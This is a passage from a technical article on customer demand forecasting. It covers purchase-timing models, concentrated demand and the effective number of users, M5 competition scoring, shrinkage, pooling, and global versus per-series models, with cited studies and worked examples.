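Platzer compared the models on the second year of grocery purchases. A simpler model in which all customers share k = 2 had an average absolute error 5.1% lower than Pareto/NBD's. Pareto/GGG had an error 3.6% lower than the shared-k model's and 9.8% lower than that of a version of Pareto/NBD fitted by simulation. Pareto/GGG's forecast of total purchases was 3,815, still 13% too high.

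*Leveraging purchase regularity for predicting customer behavior the easy way* (Reutterer, Platzer and Schröder, 2021) tests the shared-k approach on six datasets. It reports substantial improvements over models that treat purchases as random, and accuracy close or equal to that of a more complex model. A shared k is safer for infrequent customers because it adds only one parameter for the whole customer base.

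The improvement comes largely from recognising dropout sooner. If customers tend to buy regularly, a long gap without a purchase is less likely to be chance. For a grocery customer who made one repeat purchase in the first 12 weeks and then none for 40 weeks, the estimated chance of still being active is 31.9% with Pareto/NBD and 15.6% with the shared-k model. *Ticking Away the Moments* found regularity especially helpful for customers who used to buy often and have recently stopped. One or two purchases provide much less evidence of how regularly a customer buys.

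Long computing times used to make it hard to fit a separate k for each customer. Ghosh and Schein fitted a similar model, which uses a Weibull distribution for the gaps, to 5 million customers of an online retailer in 8 minutes. They estimate that the existing method would have taken three to four days, and they found no appreciable loss of accuracy.

### Dating the next purchase

A model can forecast the number of purchases well but predict their dates poorly. Suppose a customer buys at random times, with an average gap known to be exactly 30 days. The middle half of that customer's gaps will run from about 9 to 42 days. For a more regular customer, whose gaps follow a gamma distribution with shape k = 2 and the same average, the range is still about 14 to 40 days.

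*A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* tested the model on data from real customers. The model's errors in predicting the date of the next purchase were too large for practical use, though it beat simple rules at forecasting each customer's number of purchases, identifying active customers and identifying the best ones.

The model that best predicts how many purchases a customer will make may not best predict when they will make them. Korkmaz, Kuik and Fok (2013), in *Counting Your Customers*, compared models on data from CDNOW, a Dutch online grocer and a Turkish grocery chain. Pareto/NBD and an extension that allows purchase and dropout rates to be related predicted the number of purchases most accurately. For timing, the most accurate models were the same extension and PDO.

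Neural networks have not solved the problem. On three public datasets, Lee and colleagues found that their networks predicted the length of a customer's next gap no better than using the same average gap for everyone. An earlier version of their analysis seemed to show a large improvement, but they retracted it after discovering that the model's inputs included the gap it was supposed to predict.

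The networks estimated the probability of a return over time much better when that probability could change with the time since the last event. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model can estimate a likely return window, or help a company hold back messages when a return is unlikely, but it cannot choose the right day to send a message.

Calendar information added almost nothing to predictions of when Thumbtack's repeat customers would make another request. The month explained about 0.05% of the variation in the logarithm of the gaps between their requests, and adding season and region to the model did not improve its estimates of timing. Lee and colleagues tested whether the method could detect seasonal effects by adding effects of known strength to simulated data, and the model detected them. It also detected a real hour-of-day effect in New York taxi pickups. The result is good evidence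 against a useful seasonal pattern in the timing of these repeat requests, but it does not rule one out for first returns or other businesses.

### Simple rules and newer neural models

Managers often use a hiatus rule, which classifies customers as inactive once they have bought nothing for a set time. The rule uses one threshold for everyone, so it is much less prone to overfitting than a cycle estimated for each customer. Korkmaz and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Wübben and von Wangenheim that compared such rules with two statistical models, Pareto/NBD and BG/NBD, at an apparel retailer, an airline and CDNOW. The hiatus rule separated active from inactive customers better than Pareto/NBD did, and the results were similar with other thresholds. The models were better at forecasting the number of future purchases across the customer base.

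*A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* reached the opposite conclusion about identifying active customers, so neither approach is reliably better at that task. A company that only needs to decide who should receive a reminder can start with a hiatus rule and switch if a model does better on held-out data. A company that needs to order stock or estimate future revenue has to forecast the number of purchases, and the evidence favours models for that.

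Models of this kind also make good use of a short record. *Estimating Individual Customer Lifetime Values with R* (2026) points out that they do not need a separate later period to define the outcome they learn to predict, such as next year's revenue. The final fit can therefore use all the data, although testing the model still requires held-out data.

Some neural models still assume that customers buy at random times and drop out without notice. Xie trained networks to estimate each customer's purchase and dropout rates, in some cases using the Pareto/NBD likelihood. Several of these networks forecast total purchases much more accurately than Pareto/NBD did in the same test. But Xie compared eight training methods on the test customers, so the best result may partly come from having eight to choose from. *CLVAE* (2026) also uses a neural network to represent differences between customers,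 then simulates random purchases until each customer drops out.

Other networks may lose track of how long it has been since the customer's last purchase. According to *CASE* (2026), most neural models for predicting repeat purchases treat a customer's history as an ordered list of baskets. Such a list does not distinguish a gap of one week from one of six months, and the forecast cannot change until the customer buys again. *CASE* instead records purchases on a daily calendar, so each day without a purchase can change the forecast.

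## Forecasting when a few users account for most of the demand

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, and 10 of them account for 90% of demand in equal shares. Each heavy user accounts for 9% of demand and each of the other 990 for about 0.01%, so one heavy user uses as much as 891 light ones. Because total demand depends mainly on 10 users, individual ups and downs mostly don't cancel out, even though the service has 1,000 users.

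### The effective number of users

The effective number of users measures how concentrated demand is:

effective number of users = 1 ÷ sum of squared demand shares.

The effective number of users is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of demand. For 1,000 equal users, it is 1,000. If 10 heavy users each account for 9% of demand and 990 light users split the remaining 10% equally, the heavy users contribute 10 × 0.09² = 0.081 to the sum and the light users only about 0.00001, so the effective number is about 12.

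The squares come from the way variances add up. If users' demand varies independently, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances. If each user's standard deviation is also the same multiple c of their own mean, then

standard deviation of total ÷ mean of total = c ÷ √(effective number of users).

When c is 1, total demand varies by 28%, compared with 3% for 1,000 equal users. Losing one heavy user removes 9% of demand, while losing ten light users removes 0.1%.

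The effective number of users matters less when their demand rises and falls together, because a shock that affects everyone does not average out, even if all users have equal shares. If every pair of users had a correlation of 0.1, total demand would vary by 42% in the concentrated service and by 32% in the service with equal shares.

### Gabaix's result for very unequal sizes

Economists face the same problem when they study how firms affect national output. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) starts from the usual argument that changes at individual firms cannot cause booms and recessions. If a million equally sized firms each vary independently by 12% a year, their total varies by only 0.012% (12%/√1,000,000), which is far too little to cause a boom or recession.

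The argument fails when firm sizes are very unequal. The sizes of US firms roughly follow Zipf's law, which means that the number of firms larger than x is proportional to 1/x. The second-largest firm is then about half the size of the largest, the third about a third, and so on. If the smallest of N firms has size 1, the largest has size N and the total is

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ N × ln N.

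With N firms, the largest firm's share is therefore about 1/ln N, which shrinks very slowly as N grows. The volatility of the total falls at the same rate, rather than the usual 1/√N. Going from 1,000 firms to a million halves it, whereas with firms of equal size it would fall to about one thirty-second. In Gabaix's simulations of a million firms, the total typically varied by 1.4%, as much as it would with about 69 firms of equal size.

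The calculation assumes that large firms are as volatile as small ones in percentage terms. If a firm were made up of many independent units, its volatility would fall with the square root of its size, but Gabaix reports that actual volatility falls with the sixth root at most. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) examines models that apply the same reasoning within a firm, whose sales may depend on a few products or large customers, and finds that large firms are even more volatile than those models predict. If the sixth-root rule held for the service's users, each heavy user would vary by 32% instead of 100%. Total demand would vary by 9% instead of 28%, but 9% is still three times the figure for equal users.

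Economists dispute how much of the business cycle this explains. Gabaix attributes about one-third of the variation in US output growth to the 100 largest firms. Mandel and Veetil argue in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026) that firms' shocks may explain only a small part, because new shocks arrive before old ones have worked through the supply network, and the two partly cancel. This objection matters little for a demand forecast. Demand for a service is the sum of its users' demand, so each user affects the total in proportion to its share, whether or not shocks spread between firms.

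### Concentration in real data

Network traffic can be almost as concentrated as the example. *Statistical User Model for the Internet Access* (Pellicer-Lostao, Morato and López-Ruiz) reports internet traffic at a Spanish university on five working days in 2003 and 2004. Of roughly 1,700 active users, the heaviest 7–8% accounted for 83–87% of downloads, which the study rounds to 10% and 90%. The lightest quarter accounted for about 0.01%. On the first day there were about 121 heavy users. If they had all downloaded the same amount, the effective number of users would have been about 160, but it was lower because their downloads differed widely.

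Product sales are less concentrated. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, found that 80% of unit sales came from 11–21% of items in six categories at Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain, 37% of items in the Walmart data from the M5 forecasting competition, and 42% of items at Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador.

There is little public evidence on how concentrated demand is among users of cloud services. In *Topology-based Clusterwise Regression for User Segmentation and Demand Forecasting*, Rivera-Castro, Pletnev and colleagues (2020) released data from a large cloud provider and knew of no other public dataset on business demand in that sector. They describe a mix of occasional users with small budgets and intensive users, but don't report how demand is divided among them. A cloud or subscription company therefore has to measure how concentrated its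 own demand is.

One month of data is too little to measure the effective number of users. Suppose 1,000 users have the same average demand, and each one's monthly demand has a standard deviation equal to its mean. In one month's data, their effective number will be about 500 rather than 1,000, because some users happen to have a busy month. With a year of data, it will be about 920 if each user's demand is independent from month to month.

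### When a cycle belongs to one account

Suppose one of the ten heavy users accounts for 9% of weekly demand, all of it on Mondays, while everyone else's demand is spread evenly over the week. Monday then gets 9% + 91%/7 = 22% of weekly demand, and every other day gets 13%. Total demand is about 70% higher on Monday than on any other day, although 999 of the 1,000 users have no weekly pattern.

This peak is a real pattern that will pass a significance test and appear again in held-out data for as long as the account keeps its routine. It is a mistake to treat it as a habit of users in general, because a forecast that includes the peak will be wrong for any other user. The forecast of total demand will also fail as soon as the account changes its schedule or leaves.

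Several heavy users can also create a weekly pattern by chance. If each user concentrates their demand on one day of the week, chosen independently and with equal probability, each day should receive about 14% of demand on average. In the concentrated service, a day's share would typically differ from that by 10 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points in a service with 1,000 equal users.

Heavy users can create a cycle in total demand, but they can also hide one that other users follow. On the first day of the university study, the heavy group made 46% of its downloads between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., compared with 26% for the middle group, which contained about two-thirds of users. The heavy group accounted for most of the traffic, so the figure for the whole network was 43%. A forecast that applied the network's daily profile to the middle group would have overestimated that group's night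 traffic by about 65%.

Gabaix uses an example to show how to tell a large firm's shock from one common to all firms. Suppose one firm produces half of output and a million tiny firms produce the rest. Output rises by 3%, the large firm grows by 6%, and a sample of the small firms averages no growth. A common shock of 3% would have raised the small firms' average too, so the increase probably came from the large firm. When total demand jumps, a forecaster can similarly check whether the typical light user's demand also changed.

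### What one model for everyone learns

Suppose a company forecasts each user's demand as their average multiplied by a month-end effect that all users share, but heavy users actually order 40% more than their average at the end of the month and light users order 40% less. The fitted effect is a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on the loss, the error measure that fitting minimises.

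With squared error, a user's weight is proportional to the square of their average demand. A heavy user with 891 times the average demand of a light user therefore counts about 794,000 times as much. The table compares this with three alternatives. The Tweedie loss is a variant of the Poisson loss for data with many zeros.

| What the model minimises | Weight of each user | Combined weight of the ten heavy users | Fitted month-end effect |
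|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in units | Average demand squared | 99.99% | +40% |
| Poisson loss in units | Average demand | 90% | +32% |
| Tweedie loss in units, power 1.1 | Average demand to the power 0.9 | 82% | +26% |
| Squared error after dividing by each user's average | Equal | 1% | −39% |

With squared error, the 990 light users have almost no influence on the forecasts made for them. At month-end the model forecasts 140% of their average demand, but they order 60%. Giving every user equal weight fixes this but produces equally bad forecasts for the accounts that make up 90% of demand. The main problem here is the shared month-end effect, not the loss function. The model needs separate month-end effects for heavy and light users, which adds only one parameter.

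Iyer and Dabbeeru compared two retail models that weight items differently. LightGBM, a gradient-boosting model, was fitted to unit sales with a Tweedie or Poisson loss, which gave more weight to items with high sales. The other model, a neural network that carries a learned summary of each item forward in time, by default scales sales by the item's usual level so that all items count equally. On fast-selling items, LightGBM was clearly more accurate in six of nine datasets, and the network in the other three. On slow-selling items, the network was more accurate in five datasets and LightGBM in four.

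The direction of this result fits the weighting argument, but the evidence is weak because the models differ in many other ways and the result for slow items is close to even. When Iyer and Dabbeeru changed the network's loss to favour high-volume items, its overall error rose on most datasets in the first trial, even though the error measure also gives those items more weight.

### What a demand-weighted score hides

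If the service's forecasts have an error of 10% for heavy users and 100% for everyone else, the demand-weighted error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%. A forecast of zero for a user who orders something has an error of 100%. A model could therefore forecast zero for 990 of the 1,000 users and still have a demand-weighted error of 19%. The average error per user would be 99%.

The weighted score also affects where a team puts its effort. Reducing the heavy users' error from 10% to 9% improves the score as much as reducing everyone else's from 100% to 91%.

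The M5 competition used a weighted score of this kind. According to *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), entrants forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales at twelve levels, from the company total down to one product in one store. In the formula given in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues, 2021), each level had one-twelfth of the total weight, divided among its series in proportion to their dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data.

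*M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (Rahul, 2020), a set of notes on a talk by Chris Fry of Google, reports that 90% of this weight came from 11% of the series. The figure is plausible, but much of the concentration comes from counting the same sales again in large totals, so it does not mean that 11% of products made 90% of sales. The top nine levels had 75% of the weight by design, and they contain only 154 series, as *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) points out. Even if sales had been equal within every level, the effective number of series behind the score would have been only 68.

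Because so few series determined the score, the ranking of the entries was unstable. Hewamalage and colleagues split the products at random into two halves, ranked the five best entries on each half and repeated this for 76 splits. With the official score, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.29. Without the dollar weights it was 0.58, and when every series counted equally it was 1.00. However, equal weights make the company and store totals almost irrelevant to the score.

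The weighted score also made the winner's advantage look more general than it was. According to Rahul's notes, the winning entry was 22.4% more accurate than the best statistical benchmark. But Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that the winning entry had a lower squared error than that benchmark, a simple exponential smoothing method, on only 58.5% of the series. The benchmark beat all the top five entries on 19.3% of the series.

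### A procedure for concentrated demand

1. Plot cumulative shares. Rank users from largest to smallest by their demand over the past year, plot the running total and calculate the effective number of users. In the example, the curve reaches 90% after 1% of users. This costs almost nothing, but the ranking must use only data from before the forecast origin. Otherwise the heavy group will include users who just happened to be busy during the test.

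2. Refit the model without the top users. Remove the largest user, refit, and repeat for each of the others. In the Monday example, removing one account lowers Monday's share from 22% to 14%, the same as any other day. Then remove all ten together to see the pattern among the rest. That pattern will be noisy if those users rarely order. A cycle that disappears in this test should stay in the forecast of the account that caused it, and so in the total.

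3. Report errors by usage group. For snack crackers at Dominick's, Iyer and Dabbeeru found that LightGBM had a scaled error of 0.50 on fast-selling items and 1.15 on slow ones, a difference that the overall figure of 0.78 conceals. The drawback is that each group contains less data than the whole. An average over ten heavy users can change a lot because of one of them, and with many groups, some will look good or bad by chance.

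4. Forecast the largest accounts individually. If the forecast for each user is their average demand, halving the errors for the ten heavy users cuts the typical error in the total from 28% to 14%. Perfect forecasts for all 990 light users would leave it at 28%. Heavy users usually have enough history to support a model of their own, and the company can ask them about their plans. The cost is ten models to maintain, each of which can overfit its account's noise.

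These forecasts should also allow for heavy users leaving. Suppose ten users each account for 9% of demand, and each has a 5% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaves is about 40%. The expected loss is 4.5% of demand, but the actual loss will be zero, 9%, 18% or more. Capacity planners need those scenarios as well as the average.

5. Model the rest as a group. The combined demand of the 990 light users varies by only 3% of its own average, so it is easy to forecast, and any cycle in it is likely to be one that many users share. But a group forecast cannot show which users will order, and it reacts late when a light user becomes a heavy one, which would add 9% to total demand. The company should therefore review the groups regularly. Light users also matter more when demand is less concentrated, as at CDNOW, where customers with no earlier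 repeat purchase made 18% of later purchases.

### Grouping customers at a cloud provider

A company can group customers by behavior instead of size and fit a model to each group. Rivera-Castro and colleagues tested this on records of computing time that a cloud provider's customers booked in 2017 and 2018. The provider had to forecast demand from millions of customers, most of whom had short histories in which seasonality was hard to detect.

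The researchers built three time series for each customer, tracking how recently the customer had used the service, how often, and how much they had spent. They clustered customers by the shapes of these series and combined the three sets of clusters into one. They then fitted a separate forecasting model to each cluster and moved customers with above-average errors to the cluster whose model fitted them best. They repeated these two steps until the fit stopped improving. A classifier assigned new customers to the final clusters.

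The main forecasting model was matrix factorisation, which describes each customer's demand as a mixture of a few patterns that all customers share. The table gives its average error when the researchers fitted it to all customers together and when they fitted it by cluster. It also includes their baseline, the Theta method. They combined the clusters using either how often each customer fell into each cluster or how often two customers fell into the same one.

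| Customers | Theta, no clusters | Factorisation, no clusters | Factorisation, clusters by customer | Factorisation, clusters by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 2.44 | 1.49 | 0.22 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Clustering lowered the error in every batch, in one case by 86%. One would expect this if a single model for everyone had imposed some customers' patterns on others. But the size of the improvement is unreliable. Clustering by pair had about a third of the error of clustering by customer with 2,600 customers, and about five times the error with 5,000.

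The comparison may also be unfair. The researchers trained the clusters on 2,000 customers and tested them on others, but they appear to have scored the unclustered models on the whole batch. Their error measure does not adjust for a customer's size, so a few heavy customers in only one of the test sets could produce a large difference. They also did not report errors by usage group, which would have shown whether light users benefited.

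Rivera-Castro and colleagues warn that the method does not work for extremely sparse data, which makes it least suitable for the users who are hardest to forecast. It is also much slower than fitting one model to everyone, and the provider had not yet put the system into use when the study was published. A company with similar data could first try the much simpler division into heavy and light users, and adopt clustering only if it lowers the error for both groups on the same held-out customers.

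## Sharing information across users and products

Most users and products have too little history to support their own cycle model, but a company usually has thousands of such histories. Pooling means estimating something from many histories together. If the histories share a cycle, it can be clear in the pooled data even when each history is mostly noise.

### How pooling makes a weak cycle usable

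In Kolassa's simulation, one series needs 28 years of data before twelve separately estimated monthly values forecast better than a flat average. Twenty-eight series with one year each contain as much data, and if they share one seasonal pattern, a forecaster can estimate it from all of them and still give each series its own average. With N such series, estimating the pattern adds 825/N to the expected squared error, and using it removes 29.9.

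| Series pooled, one year each | Error added by estimating the pattern | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 83 | 1,058 |
| 28 | 29 | 1,004 |
| 100 | 8 | 983 |
| Flat average, no pattern | – | 1,005 |

This calculation assumes that the noise is independent across series. A heatwave or a competitor's closure affects many products in the same month, and averaging over more products does not remove its effect. If every pair of series has a noise correlation of 0.1, estimating the pattern from 100 series adds 90 instead of 8, which is three times what the pattern removes. In this case the forecaster would need about three years of data, however many products there are, because a hundred one-year histories of the same year still contain only one December.

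### Group seasonal indices

The simplest way to pool is to calculate one set of seasonal indices for a group of products. An index of 1.5 for December means December demand is 1.5 times the monthly average. The forecaster divides the group's total demand in each calendar month by its average monthly total, then multiplies each product's average monthly demand by that month's index. A product that averages two units a month then gets a December forecast of three, even if it sold none last December.

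Seasonal indices calculated from total demand mostly reflect large accounts. Averaging each user's own indices avoids this, but indices from sparse histories are erratic. A customer whose only order of the year fell in December has an index of 12 for December and zero for every other month. A practical compromise is to add up demand separately for heavy and light users.

### Shrinking individual estimates

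A group index ignores real differences between users. Shrinkage keeps part of each user's own estimate and pulls the rest towards the group average:

shrunk estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = n/(n + φ).

Here n is the number of observations for the user, and φ is the noise variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the true values across users. The more alike the users' true values are, the larger φ is and the less weight each user's own record gets.

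If the average Tuesday share is one-seventh, or 14%, and users' true shares typically differ from it by about 6 percentage points, φ is about 36. For the user with three of four orders on a Tuesday, w is then 4/40 = 0.1, and the shrunk Tuesday share is 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 14% = 20%. If the user had placed 27 of 36 orders on Tuesdays, w would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 45%.

The forecaster can estimate φ from the spread of users' records. If everyone orders at random, Tuesday shares based on four orders have a variance of about 0.031. Real differences of 6 percentage points raise the variance by 8%, to 0.033. That increase is about five times its standard error with 10,000 users, but half its standard error with 100. If the spread is no larger than chance would produce, every user gets the group average, which removes weekday habits that appeared by chance.

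Shrinkage also improves estimates of how much a product sells. The product with the highest recorded sales has probably been lucky, and a product with no sales probably has some demand. For products whose sales follow Poisson distributions, a formula that Herbert Robbins published in 1956 estimates the expected demand of a product that sold x units:

(x + 1) × number of products that sold x + 1 units ÷ number that sold x units.

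If 500 products sold nothing last month and 200 sold one unit, the products with no sales should average 200/500 = 0.4 units next month. Such estimates are erratic when few products sold a given number of units, so they need smoothing.

Anderson, Ho-Nguyen and Radchenko (2025) applied this approach to stock decisions in *Poisson Inventory Models with Many Items*. In their simulations, it could be very effective with only about 100 products. Splitting products into groups, such as separating biographies from other books, was likely to bring only small benefits. They also warn against treating the shrunk rate as exact. Stock levels depend on how high demand might go, so the calculation has to include the remaining uncertainty about each product's rate.

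### Top-down and reconciled forecasts

A top-down forecast predicts the group's total and divides it among the members, usually by their past shares. Kolassa notes that this method models changes in the total well and is easy to explain, but goes wrong if the members' demand does not rise and fall together.

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared top-down and bottom-up forecasts of Walmart sales. One benchmark used automatic exponential smoothing to forecast the company's total, then divided it among 30,490 product-store series in proportion to their sales over the last 28 days. Another chose a smoothing model for each series. At the product-store level, both had a weighted RMSSE of 0.915, compared with 0.932 for simple exponential smoothing, which has no weekly pattern.

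One shared pattern therefore did as well as 30,490 separately chosen models, although it was only about 2% better than using no pattern. For the company total, the top-down model's error was 0.470, about half the 0.921 of simple exponential smoothing. The weekly cycle is strong in the total but almost invisible in the sales of one product at one store.

Reconciliation forecasts every level separately and then adjusts the forecasts so that they add up. Suppose the forecast is 110 for a total but 60 and 40 for its two products. The simplest method minimizes the sum of squared changes, which gives 63.3 and 43.3 for the products and 106.7 for the total. More advanced versions change the less reliable forecasts more. In the M5 benchmarks, averaging the top-down and bottom-up forecasts lowered the product-store error from 0.915 to 0.905.

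Product forecasts can become less accurate when they are adjusted towards forecasts of the totals. The M5 runner-up scaled its product forecasts to follow a neural network's forecasts of the five highest levels of aggregation. Among the 50 best entries, it ranked first at four of the upper levels but 48th or 49th at the three lowest.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model applies shrinkage to several parts of a forecast at once and estimates the group's distribution from the data. *TSB-HB* (Bai and Chu, 2025) introduces one for intermittent demand. Like the TSB method, the model multiplies the probability of a sale by the expected sale size. It shrinks the probability with the formula above, where n is the number of periods in the record, including empty ones. It shrinks the average sale size on a logarithmic scale, according to the number of sales. A product that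 has never sold gets the group's typical sale size.

Bai and Chu took the histories of 3,649 products from an online retailer, fitted the model on the first third of each, and tested it on the rest. Its RMSSE was 1.180, compared with 1.190 for ADIDA and 1.218 for TSB, though TSB had a slightly lower absolute error.

A later version of the model gives recent data more weight. Bai and Chu ran it with and without pooling, and measured the error of forecasts for several quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. When they kept only the last six observations of each series, pooling lowered the error by 11.8% for Royal Air Force spare parts, 5.2% for one set of car parts (Auto) and 2.3% for another (Carparts). With longer histories, the gain on Auto fell to 1.2%. On the full Carparts histories, turning pooling off lowered the error by 2.2%. Pooling barely changed the error for the M5 series,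 even with only 28 days of history.

How much weight the model gives each series' own history helps explain when the model works well. The table compares the model with DeepAR, a neural network trained on many series together.

| Data | Median weight on a series' own record | Error, Bai and Chu's model | Error, DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force parts | 0.11 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Auto | 0.42 | 0.291 | 0.299 |
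| Carparts | 0.63 | 0.315 | 0.313 |
| Online retailer | 0.90 | 0.854 | 0.820 |
| M5 | 0.93 | 1.485 | 1.263 |

The simple model outperforms the network where individual records are weak but does worse where they are strong. DeepAR's advantage on the two daily datasets may come partly from calendar information, which Bai and Chu's model leaves out. The air force result is less impressive because a forecast of zero for every part scored 0.267.

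### Global models and the M5 competition

A global model is one model fitted to many series together. *Comparing local and global forecasting models on highly intermittent time series* (Mścisz, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, explains a proof by Montero-Manso and Hyndman that a global model can, in principle, reproduce the forecasts of any set of separately fitted models, even if the series are unrelated. A method that fits each series separately gives the same forecast for two identical histories, so a single rule that maps histories to forecasts can match it. Because a global model doesn't add parameters with every new series, as separate models do, it can be more detailed than any of the separate models and still fit less noise in total.

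The M5 competition provides the best-known evidence. Its data cover 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores over 5.4 years and include prices, special events and the days on which shoppers could use food benefits. Teams forecast daily sales over the next 28 days for each of the 30,490 product-store series, and the organisers summed these forecasts to score the higher levels of aggregation.

Virtually all of the 50 best entries learned from many series at once. The winner, YeonJun Im, averaged six LightGBM forecasts for each series, using 220 models in all. Each model pooled the products in one store, or in one category or department within a store, so none was fitted to all 30,490 series together.

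The table compares its weighted RMSSE with that of automatic exponential smoothing, fitted to each product-store series and added up.

| Level | Series | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| State | 3 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Category | 3 | 0.478 | 0.277 | 42% |
| Department | 7 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% |
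| State and category | 9 | 0.577 | 0.390 | 32% |
| State and department | 21 | 0.654 | 0.474 | 28% |
| Store and category | 30 | 0.643 | 0.480 | 25% |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4% |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |

The gain almost disappears for single products, the level at which a store orders stock, because most of the error there comes from noise that no model can forecast. In the totals, that noise largely cancels out and shared patterns matter more.

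Of the 5,507 teams, 415 (7.5%) beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. Kolassa suggests treating that share as a rough estimate of anyone's chance of beating the benchmark, but acknowledges that many teams may have lost interest after their first entry. He also suspects that Walmart's sales are unusually easy to forecast with exponential smoothing, because the company relies less on promotions than most retailers.

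### How much of the gain comes from pooling

The M5 winner also used prices, promotions and events, so its 22% overall advantage does not measure the value of pooling. Two of the organisers' benchmarks allow a closer comparison. At the product-store level, a small neural network had an error of 0.920 when fitted globally and 0.943 when fitted to each series. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had errors of 0.932 and 0.940. But the global forest did worse on the company total, where its error was 1.062, compared with 0.960 for the forests fitted to each series. A global model can err in the same direction on thousands of series, and those errors add up in a total instead of cancelling.

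Mścisz compared global and separate versions of LightGBM, using the same settings for both. The data were weekly shipments of 1,200 products from a label manufacturer. On average, a product had no shipments in 91% of weeks. The models forecast 13 weeks from each of three successive dates.

| Method | Weighted RMSSE, weekly | Relative error in 13-week totals | MASE, products weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
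| Always zero | 0.247 | 1.00 | 0.140 |
| LightGBM, global | 0.259 | 0.77 | 0.281 |
| TSB | 0.283 | 1.06 | 0.282 |
| LightGBM, one per product | 0.362 | 1.36 | 0.339 |
| Historical mean | 0.419 | 2.63 | 0.745 |

The global model had a 29% lower weekly error than the separate models. Some of that difference may come from using the same settings for both, since settings that suit 1,200 histories may be too flexible for one history of 53 to 87 weeks. The global model clearly beat TSB on the volume-weighted measures but only matched it when every product counted equally. It beat the all-zero forecast only on 13-week totals, and an exploratory split suggests that this advantage came from products with zeros in less than 90% of weeks.

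The global model had no calendar inputs, so it did not gain from sharing a seasonal cycle. It may have learned how demand fades when a product goes out of use. Of the 1,200 series, 722 had no demand in any of the three test periods, which also explains why the historical mean did so badly. DeepAR failed on these data, forecasting between 12.58 and 12.66 units a week for every product in the first test period, whether the product was dormant or shipping hundreds of thousands of units.

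Pooling more series does not always improve forecasts. In *Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting*, Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2026) studied 46,841 daily series of hygiene products from a retailer in Southeast Europe. They compared one model for the whole category with separate models for its 27 product groups, which still pooled about 1,700 series each on average. For weekly sales, XGBoost's typical error was 4.83 units with group models and 5.05 with one model. LightGBM's was 4.85 and 4.95, respectively.

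*Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that used a different selection of the retailer's data, also found that a single model raised errors, by 2–3%. The tree models in the 2026 comparison received each day's actual sales before forecasting the next day, so its results are weak evidence about forecasts made months ahead. The neural networks did worse than the tree models, but two of the networks have identical results on all eight measures in one part of the table, which looks like a copying error.

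Mścisz also describes a 2022 study by Spiliotis and colleagues of 3,300 products at a Greek retailer. Every type of machine-learning model except neural networks was less accurate when fitted to all products together, and the best models were boosted trees fitted to each product separately. Most of those products sold regularly, so their own histories were more informative than those of the label manufacturer.

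### When pooling fails

A group may contain several cycles. If half of its products peak in June and the other half in December, the pooled index can be nearly flat and hide both patterns. Pooling can also impose a season on products that have none. Suppose a share f of 100 series like Kolassa's follow the pattern and the rest are flat. The pooled pattern is then f times its true size, and using it removes f² × 29.9 from the average squared error. Estimating the pattern adds 8, so using it reduces the average error only if at least 53 of the 100 series follow the pattern. Even when 80 do, the squared error for the other 20 rises by about 27.

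Heavy users can dominate the shared pattern. If every user's demand is equally noisy relative to its average, the accuracy of an index calculated from total demand depends on the effective number of users. In a service with 1,000 users but an effective number of 12, estimating a pattern as weak as Kolassa's would add 825/12 = 69 to the error, more than twice what the pattern removes.

A global model can also stop pooling without the forecaster noticing. If its inputs include a user identifier, a decision tree can split on it until a branch contains one user, then split that user's orders by weekday. This recreates the busiest-day rule, which fits a separate parameter to every user's noise. A precise account-opening date can also act as an identifier. Mścisz's global model included a product code in its inputs, so it may have memorised some individual histories.

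To check for memorisation, the forecaster can fit the model with and without the identifier and compare the errors on later data. The forecaster can also leave some users out of the fitting and forecast their demand from their own histories. If the errors are much larger for these users than for similar users in the fitting data, the model has probably memorised individuals. Requiring a minimum number of observations in each branch limits memorisation.

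### Testing whether a group shares a cycle

1. Compare different users in different years. Divide the group at random into two halves, calculate seasonal indices for one half in one year and the other half in another year, and correlate them. Using different years prevents a one-off shock from looking like a shared season. For 100 series like Kolassa's, the expected correlation is about 0.64, compared with 0.03 for two single series. With only twelve months, unrelated patterns often have correlations of 0.3 in either direction, so the comparison needs repeating with other years.

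2. Average the autocorrelations. Mścisz did this for the 1,200 label products and found no significant value at any lag, including 52 weeks, so the models did not include calendar inputs. This checks whether the series share a period, but not whether they peak at the same time. It is also a weak test of a yearly cycle here, because no series was longer than 126 weeks.

3. Forecast series that did not contribute to the pattern. Estimate the indices from some of the series and apply them to the others in a later period. Compare the result with a flat average, and count how many series improve as well as how much the average error falls. If the heavy users improve and most light users get worse, the two groups need separate indices.

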